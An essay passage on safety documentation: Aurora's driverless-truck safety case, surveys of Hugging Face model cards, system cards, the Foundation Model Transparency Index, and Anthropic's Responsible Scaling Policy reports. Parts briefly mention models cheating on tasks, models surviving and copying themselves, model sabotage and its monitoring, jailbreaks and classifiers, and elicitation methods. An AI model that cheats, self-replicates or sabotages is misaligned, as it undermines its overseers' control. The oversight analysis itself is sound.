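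Because the software was still in development, rotable could treat the missing evidence as a list of things to build, and it planned to revise the case every three months. The same result would have been embarrassing for a finished product, which is a good argument for starting early. Hauer left the project while the evidence was still missing, so it is unclear whether the schedules became any fairer. Outsiders can't inspect the argument either, since rotable's details are confidential.

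Reisinger and Wazir later described work with three development teams in the same wider project in *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*. A lot depended on whether a team had the necessary data skills and was willing to spend time and money on fairness. The project worked with small companies, start-ups and cultural organisations, but could not recruit a large firm.

### Aurora's observer

In its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), Aurora pledged not to launch its driverless trucks until it had completed the safety case for its first driverless operations. This made the safety case a condition of doing business, so completing it was a real use. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora began regular driverless runs between Dallas and Houston around the start of May 2025, with Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach. If Aurora kept its pledge, it must have considered the safety case complete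 by then.

Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person in the driver's seat. Its chief executive explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson was confident that the trucks didn't need a person there, and cited the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. Aurora agreed anyway, out of respect for a long-standing partner.

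The change was smaller than it sounds. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that observers had already been riding in the back when Aurora expected bad weather. The system didn't drive in bad weather, so the truck would pull over and the observer could drive it the rest of the way. Urmson wrote that the observer in the front seat would not operate the vehicle, while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Both can be true, but the difference matters because an observer who never touches the controls can't do much about a faulty part.

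Aurora's figures don't show whether PACCAR was right to worry. They average about 270 tests per requirement, which is a lot, but they don't show whether any test covered the prototype parts or who decided what counted as a pass. Urmson also cited more than 6,000 driverless miles, but fatal truck crashes are so rare per mile that 6,000 miles without one is almost no evidence about the risk of one.

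PACCAR declined to comment to Axios, so its reasons are unknown. It may have studied the safety case and disagreed with it, or never have seen it. It may also have thought the trucks were safe but not wanted to share the blame if one crashed. Some signs suggest that the tension predated the launch. The logo of Peterbilt, PACCAR's brand, was missing from the trucks in Aurora's launch photographs. Two days before Urmson's announcement, Bleecker Street Research had also suggested that the companies disagreed about the timing, although Bleecker is a short seller and profits when a share price falls.

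Aurora owned the trucks and told Axios that it had validated and approved them for driverless use itself. It therefore both wrote the argument and accepted it, though acceptance is traditionally left to an independent reviewer. PACCAR had influence because Aurora's long-term plan depends on manufacturers being comfortable selling trucks equipped with its system to freight carriers, who will pay Aurora by the mile. Volvo, Aurora's other manufacturing partner, told Axios that it would remove the safety driver only after its own thorough evaluation.

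The truck's manufacturer, which knew the parts best, asked for a precaution after the trucks had already been driving without anyone at the wheel. Aurora took the precaution within weeks, which could be seen as caution working well, but it did so for the sake of the partnership and insisted that its safety case showed no need. Either the prototype parts were a real danger and the safety case had a serious gap, or the safety case was sound and the manufacturer still wasn't reassured.

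Aurora has since expanded. In July 2026 it introduced a second generation of trucks with another manufacturer, International (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). The engineering company Roush aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 of these trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). The trade press calls the trucks driverless, but there may still be someone in the cab, because Aurora also used that word in the title of its announcement that it was putting an observer behind the wheel. By June, Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles, and Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with its system (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*).

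Unions, as well as manufacturers, try to influence the rules for driverless trucks. In August 2026, Aurora and its rival Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the rules behind the permits repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

In one way, Kodiak has been more open about its progress. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company announced in September that the safety case for its driverless long-haul service was 93% complete. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that it plans to remove the observer from its own trucks on that route by the end of the year. The 93% is hard to interpret. If Hauer's team had assembled 93% of its 80 pieces of evidence, five or six would still be missing,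 and the strength of the case would depend on which ones. A launch date also puts pressure on whoever has to judge the remaining 7%.

### Costs, data and other people's parts

A research group could have discovered some of these problems without any customers. For example, the SMIRK team, the medical companies and Zeller all had trouble getting from a hazard to a justified number.

The purpose of the SMIRK project was to write a safety case, so time spent on documentation advanced its goal. When an engineer at a medical company fills in a development log, that time isn't spent improving the product the company sells. SMIRK's engineers could also generate more pedestrian data whenever they needed it, while the medical companies depended on hospitals for every record.

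In real products, the people who can make a safety claim true often work for different organisations. The mammogram company can't train a hospital's radiologists, and Aurora didn't design PACCAR's parts. SMIRK's car was simulated, so no supplier could object to it and no truck maker depended on the result. Its industrial partners did hesitate to put their names to a safety claim, which hinted at the problem.

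One remedy would be to record beside each claim which organisation has accepted it and what evidence that organisation saw. Before the first driverless run to Houston, this record would have shown whether PACCAR accepted the claims about its prototype parts in the safety case.

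## Surveys of model cards as people filled them in

A developer can publish a model card without anyone's approval, whereas Aurora had to satisfy a truck maker and the driverless train project had to undergo an assessor's review. Model cards are therefore plentiful, and researchers have mostly studied them by counting which sections developers filled in.

### The form and its Hugging Face version

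Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect how well the model works.
4. Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why in that way.
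5. Evaluation data: the datasets used for testing.
6. Training data: the same details for the datasets used in training, if the developer can share them.
7. Quantitative analyses: test results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Most of the evidence about model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a trained model. Its version of the card also has sections on environmental impact and getting started. The site takes a model's README file, the usual place for notes about a piece of software, and displays it under the label "Model Card" without checking the contents. A developer can therefore publish a model card without having heard of model cards.

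### Thirty-two thousand cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), some of them Hugging Face employees, published the best-known count in *What's documented in AI?*. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. To identify the sections in each card, the team searched for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

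| Section | Share of all cards | Share among the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures are shares of the model cards. More than half of the models on the site had no card, so only about 7% of all models had a limitations section.

The training section is probably the easiest to fill in, because developers have just trained the model when they write the card. Hugging Face's research with users found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. The gap was also growing, as the training section became more common and most of the others became rarer.

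The environmental section was also becoming more common, mostly because a model-building tool inserted standard text for it. That text appeared in 542 of the 639 cards with the section, which leaves 97 of the 32,111 cards in which a person may have written about the model's emissions.

A filled-in section could still lack the information users needed. Evaluation sections tended to give averages over a whole test set, not the breakdowns by group that cards were meant to provide. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but doesn't tell users where the model fails.

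### Do fuller cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people respond to model cards. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words, and one member of the team wrote a detailed card for each. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For each batch, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the upload with those in the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

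In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, which contained 26 of the 42 models, the new cards made no visible difference, as downloads rose by 2.2% (interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and those of the comparison models rose by 2.4%.

The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models as well. The question remains open, though a larger experiment might settle it, as the team says.

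Downloads are also an odd measure of success. A good card should put some people off the model by showing that it doesn't suit their purpose. If a hospital reads the limitations section and looks elsewhere, the card has worked, but the lost download would count against it in the experiment.

The most useful number may be the time it took to write a card, which averaged 40 minutes for about 600 words. Developers therefore can't easily claim that a decent card takes too long to write. But nobody can test a model on older women, younger women and every other relevant group in 40 minutes, so a card written that quickly mostly collects what people already know about the model.

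### Prompting developers to write more

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied fewer documents but read them more closely. They collected 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used model cards, and 30 from GitHub projects that never mentioned them. They first tried to judge how well each document described its model, but the readers disagreed too much, so they switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of information was present.

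For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. Only 32% explained what the model should not be used for, and 35% included some discussion of ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% backed it up with measurements. The cards from companies and from the GitHub projects that had opted in were generally more complete. Calling a document a model card evidently did little by itself to make it more complete, since the 50 Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the documents that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

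A "yes" could also cover very different amounts of detail. One question was whether the document describes the inputs the model is meant for. Nvidia's card for a detector of people, bags and faces specifies the image size and lists possible problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. The card for a Dutch language model states little more than that the text should be in Dutch.

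Bhat's team then built a tool to help developers write better model cards. It displays every section of the card beside the code while a data scientist works, with a short explanation and links to good examples. It warns the user if any section is empty when they export the card. The team asked 16 data scientists to work on a deliberately poor card, eight with the tool and eight without.

Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the fact that the model used race as an input, compared with none of the eight people without it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the group with the tool one time in ten by chance. Bhat and colleagues also concede that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompts, because they had just told everyone in both groups about model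 cards.

In the same experiment, the researchers planted three errors in the card, places where it contradicted the code, without telling the participants. Each group of eight had 24 chances to correct an error. The group with the tool corrected nine and the group without it corrected ten, even though the tool could link sections of the card to the code they described. Prompts may get people to fill in a blank, but in this small test they didn't help people notice that a filled-in section was wrong. None of the large surveys would have detected such errors either, since they only record whether a section is there.

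### Newer counts

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had 1.86 million models and that 67% of them had a card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Many models on the site are adaptations of other models, and Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the original's. Roughly 30% of the adapted models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". This is worrying because adapting a model can change how it behaves, so the original card may no longer describe it accurately.

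The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026), examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a program that turns a model's public information into a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model and what is known about it. The program found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 9.8%, and the names of datasets for 39.4%. Almost every model had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder.

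The 16.7% can't be compared directly with the 17.4% from 2022 to judge whether anything changed in four years. The older figure is a share of cards, the newer one is a share of moderately popular models, and the two teams used different software to look for limitations. Erfan and colleagues' program also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right, because Bhat's readers found one in more than half of their documents. Erfan and colleagues accept that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear, so its zeros probably reflect the program's limits more than what developers wrote.

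*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in just 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model. Software that searches for keywords will miss some of these. The paper's own survey found evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, while Liang's count found an evaluation section in 15.4%. The paper used a far smaller sample and a different definition, but the gap is still too wide to rely on the exact percentages. The surveys do agree that developers generally write more about how they built a model than about how it might go wrong.

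### From model card to system card

The companies with the most advanced models expanded the model card into a much longer document. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. The name changed from "model" to "system" because customers of a chatbot use the model together with the company's filters, usage rules and monitoring. All of these affect what can go wrong, and a document about the model alone would leave them out.

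Mitchell and colleagues had one or two pages in mind, but some system cards now run to over a hundred. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five leading models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, including attacks by outside testers and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the model's behaviour when acting on its own, its tendency to cheat on tasks, and its possible welfare. Companies also use these documents to report whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

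Much of this would have been out of place on a card for a smile detector, and it is far more informative about dangerous abilities than anything in the 2018 template. But other information disappeared. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data details, citing competition and safety. OpenAI could cite the original proposal's exception for proprietary details, but that exception now covered most of the information the training section was meant to provide.

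### "Experimental" and "frontier"

In July 2023, leading AI companies including Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. This was narrower than promising a card for every released model. A company could owe no report if its release didn't count as public or its model didn't count as frontier. Both questions came up within a few months of each other in 2025.

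On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but only for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. The timing suggests that OpenAI treated the wider launch as the one that needed a card, although paying customers had already been using the tool for three weeks.

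Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model's safety internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, Google opened the model to free users of its Gemini app, which made it hard to call the release a limited trial. Delaying a card makes sense for a limited trial, because the company can include what it learns. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

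OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This argument has some merit, because if a company has already tested a more capable model for dangerous abilities, a weaker one is unlikely to add much danger of the same kind. But the argument doesn't apply to ordinary faults. A weaker model can still give worse answers to some groups of people, or fail in ways that matter to the programmers who build products on it, and the original model card was meant for those readers.

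| Release | Document | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 23 days late | Card published with the wider launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | About three weeks late | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | None | Not a "frontier" model |

"Late" here means after the first customers had access, though the companies would dispute counting from that moment. The terms "experimental" and "frontier" are also difficult to rely on, because the company that is supposed to publish the document decides whether they apply to its own release and model. Outsiders can check how many people have access to an "experimental" model, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a model is at the frontier, especially before anyone has published its test results. Laws have since made some of these documents compulsory, so companies no longer fully control the decision.

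### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the big developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies. Their average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group.

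The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague account of what its model can do, and now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. There are still some clear cases of companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't, even though it was one of the top scorers.

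Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The original model card format includes some of this information in its first section.

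Companies' cooperation also affects their scores. When the researchers sent companies their provisional results, the replies and discussions that followed raised the average score by almost ten points. For six companies that had not submitted reports, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company, and the humans did so on eight. A blank in a survey can therefore mean that the company disclosed nothing, or that it disclosed the answer somewhere the searchers didn't look.

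Scores also depend heavily on which questions a survey includes. Mamirov's team, using language models as scorers, gave xAI around 80%, while the Index gave it 14 out of 100. The two teams looked at different versions of xAI's model, but the gap is probably due mainly to their choice of questions. Mamirov's scorecard gives 45% of its marks for safety evaluations and critical risks. The Index has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other ingredients, and xAI earned at most three points on them. A customer worried about jailbreaks may therefore find Mamirov's scorecard more useful, while an author worried about copyright may prefer the Index.

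Neither score measures whether the published test results are true. The Index does require companies to release the code and prompts behind their evaluations so that outsiders can check the results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the questions used to test it, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score on a card comes from ability and how much from training on the answers.

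## Anthropic's reports on following its own scaling policy

Model cards describe finished models but include little about how companies decided to release them. Anthropic has published more about this in several reports since 2024 on what happened when its staff tried to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. No other company has published such a long account of working under its own framework. In the reports, Anthropic admits that nobody could measure the policy's safety margin and describes the pressure to conclude that models weren't dangerous.

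### Problems in the first eight months

Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023 and published its first reflections on it in May 2024. According to *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), having a written policy helped the company settle priorities, timelines and staffing, but the testers had more difficulty. By then, about 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or closely related areas.

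Anthropic consulted specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that they disagreed about which risks to prioritise and how a model might cause harm. Such disagreement matters because a danger has to be defined before anyone can test for it. These fields are older than AI, so the disagreement suggested that newer risks, such as models acting on their own, would also be hard to define. The specialists also helped staff spot tests that were too hard, too easy or had little to do with the threat. A dangerous model can fail a test that is too hard and look safe, while a test that is too easy can flag a harmless model as dangerous.

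Anthropic also couldn't settle how much effort its testers should put into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Elicitation matters because someone who steals a model will keep working on it. Rewording a question more clearly is plainly elicitation, but training the model on thousands of worked solutions may give it a new ability. Anthropic found no clear line between eliciting an ability and training in a new one. Testers who do no training will underestimate what a thief could do with the model, but unlimited training can make a harmless model look dangerous.

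To guard against wishful thinking, Anthropic had tried to decide in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, so that people under pressure to release a product couldn't relax the standard afterwards. It accepted that these thresholds might be crude, and five months later it gave up the practice.

### Four shortfalls and the rules that changed

In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy along with a review of its first year. Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls and changed its rules or practices after each.

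| What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The latest tests finished three days after the three-month deadline | The teams used the time to improve their elicitation | The interval became six months |
| Testers replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | The new tasks were better, and the wording was ambiguous | The policy no longer fixes tests in advance |
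| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | The risk of a large underestimate was low | Testers must match the effort expected of attackers, and staff track missing techniques |
| In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Current techniques can't give confident predictions | Informal estimates replaced the buffer |

Anthropic's three-day delay was trivial, and its reason for it was good, since rushed testers may miss what a model can do. But Anthropic could have given itself two extra weeks instead of three extra months.

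The missing elicitation techniques were more serious. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers. Another was "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. A model that completes a dangerous task on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a patient criminal can try 20 times. Anthropic left the details of the missing techniques to an internal report, so outsiders can't judge how much higher the scores might have been.

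Replacing the autonomy tasks was probably an improvement. The original tasks were placeholders, and the testers thought the new ones better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But version 2.0 went much further than allowing such substitutions. It no longer required Anthropic to use particular tests, and instead required the company to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that fixed tests can miss new dangers, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both reasons are sound, but the change removed the protection against commercial pressure that Anthropic had recommended in May.

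### Why nobody could measure the buffer

The buffer was the policy's main protection against a model becoming dangerous before Anthropic's tests detected it. The tests had to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

To show that a test did this, the company needed to know which score meant danger and how much scores rise when effective compute grows sixfold. It could estimate the rise from older models. Suppose a model with about 17 units of effective compute scored 25% on a biology test and one with 100 units scored 40%. If the trend continues in a straight line, a model with 600 units will score 55%. If experts agree that danger begins at 80%, an alarm set at 40% will go off well before that point. But models sometimes gain an ability suddenly, so the next sixfold increase could raise the score to 80%, and experts may not agree that danger begins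 there. The only sure way to check would be to build a dangerous model and test it, which is what the policy existed to prevent.

Anthropic worked around this gap with observations and rough predictions. It argued that there was little risk while models were improving fairly smoothly, but conceded that it might need proper predictions later. Version 2.0 then formalized this approach by requiring the company to give informal estimates of how more training and research would change a model's results.

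Anthropic kept the rule that it would test again after each fourfold increase in effective compute. That interval had made sense because it was shorter than the sixfold buffer, but without a known buffer it might be too long. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the tests actually trigger at 200, so the buffer is only threefold. A model with 199 units would pass, and the next compulsory test might not come until 796 units, well after the model had become dangerous, unless six months of other improvements triggered one sooner.

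Anthropic changed its thresholds too. The first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0 made that ability a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, didn't justify ASL-3. In version 2.1, from March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It had repeated a version of that promise in May 2024. Its reason for dropping the promise, that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, is plausible, but the promise had also made it harder to build a model first and decide later what counted as too dangerous.

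Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this information, because outsiders had little chance of discovering when its tests finished or which prompts its testers used. But people at the company also chose which lapses to report, decided that all four posed minimal risk and wrote the new rules. They had reason to leave out anything that would make a released model look unsafe, and they couldn't report lapses they hadn't noticed. The review is therefore good evidence that the four lapses happened, but it does little to rule out worse ones.

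### Karnofsky's account

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, led the work and published a personal account on the day of the release. He had joined the company full time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change a month later. After a year working on the replacement, he had reason to stress the old policy's faults, but he also took some of the blame for them.

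Karnofsky thought the policy had worked best against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect, which required it to make it very hard for people to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers developed classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers with harmless questions, and get the partners that sell access to Claude to run them too. Karnofsky believed that busy people cooperated because the policy had made resistance to jailbreaks a declared goal of the company. He was still unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

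The claim is hard to test, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Anthropic reports that some other companies have also introduced classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, as it had hoped, or any company with such models might have ended up doing this anyway.

Karnofsky thought the results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting its models from theft, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A model's files are enormous, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to get caught. But he worried that the company had neglected duller improvements that would protect it against more kinds of attack. Staff had also spent months working towards the security standard without agreeing on what it meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised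 access from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on data.

Karnofsky's most important admission concerns the thresholds above ASL-3. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. The company would then have had to protect its models against government-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

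Anthropic's admission that its risk assessors felt pushed towards a particular answer is more convincing than its reassurance that they resisted. A company gains little by revealing such pressure, although here the admission supported the argument for new rules. But people who have felt such pressure aren't the best judges of whether they resisted it, and Anthropic held most of the evidence an outsider would need to check that claim.

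The test results also often left Anthropic unsure which side of a threshold its model was on, even though it had more practice than any other company. Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, because real weapons require laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

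### What version 3.0 replaced

Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
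|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping better-equipped groups to make new types of weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
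| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Pursue a list of safety goals and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

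Anthropic's plan and the industry recommendation are similar for the first danger, which Anthropic already knew how to handle, and differ most for automated research. For automated research, the industry recommendation would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it on its own.

Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, describe how an escape clause changed across earlier versions of the policy. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.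 That could easily happen in a competitive industry, so the commitment already had a large loophole by October 2024. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if others didn't match them, but it now starts from looser ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

Two promises to delay remained in an appendix. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate top-level research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. Evidence of either kind will be hard to get because companies keep their unreleased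 models and security secret. Karnofsky expected these promises to do little good or harm.

The risk reports are the most useful addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish an assessment of the risk from its released models and from certain models it uses only internally. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, but it doesn't have to show that the risk is low. If it argues that the danger is acceptable largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

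Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has removed information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. Karnofsky said that the requirement should ideally apply earlier, and that the company had not done this because it lacked time. He also argued that it was prudent to practise outside review early but commit to it only at a later stage, because few organisations could yet carry it out. Anthropic has obtained outside reviews that the policy did not require.

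### How the roadmap has gone

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals and will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it can't meet them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of every change, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of each old goal, so readers can compare the company's goals with what it reported.

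Anthropic's clearest success was meeting its goal of outperforming the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its jailbreak rewards. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from those competitions, against three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the human competitions took weeks or months. Anthropic judged its own result, and the 24 combinations reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be. But the margin is large, and the company finished almost three months early.

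A security project went less smoothly. The company planned to build a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 to free people for more basic security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal but had not focused on the physical protection. The report honestly describes a partly completed project, but the archive marks it "completed".

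Anthropic only partly met its alignment goal, which was due on 1 October. It had planned to check a sample of its training data against the published principles for Claude's behaviour, and to thoroughly test its arguments that its models were safe. It ran the data check, found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing it routinely. It tested its arguments less extensively than intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful.

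Stopping a check that finds nothing may be sensible if the data is fine, but a mistake if the check is weak. An outsider can't tell from the log which was the case. Anthropic's decision would be easier to accept if it had planted some bad examples in the data and the check had caught them.

### Four revisions between April and July

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 of its scaling policy four times, and several of the changes concern oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, the company promised to disclose when it removes material from a public report, but it also narrowed access to the full report from all employees with ordinary clearance to a required minimum of 200.

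Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new types of weapon. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a group cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a group would otherwise need to recruit, for a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The required damage is smaller but the model has to do more, so it is hard to say whether the threshold has become stricter. A company could cross one version without crossing the other.

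The automated-research threshold has caused the most trouble. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, as much as it normally would in two.

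The next question was how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at its old level. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, yet an observer sees no acceleration. Under version 3.4 this doesn't count as crossing the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its staff had studied automated research for years and still needed three attempts in five months to define the threshold.

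Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the newest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

### The dispute over the pause commitment

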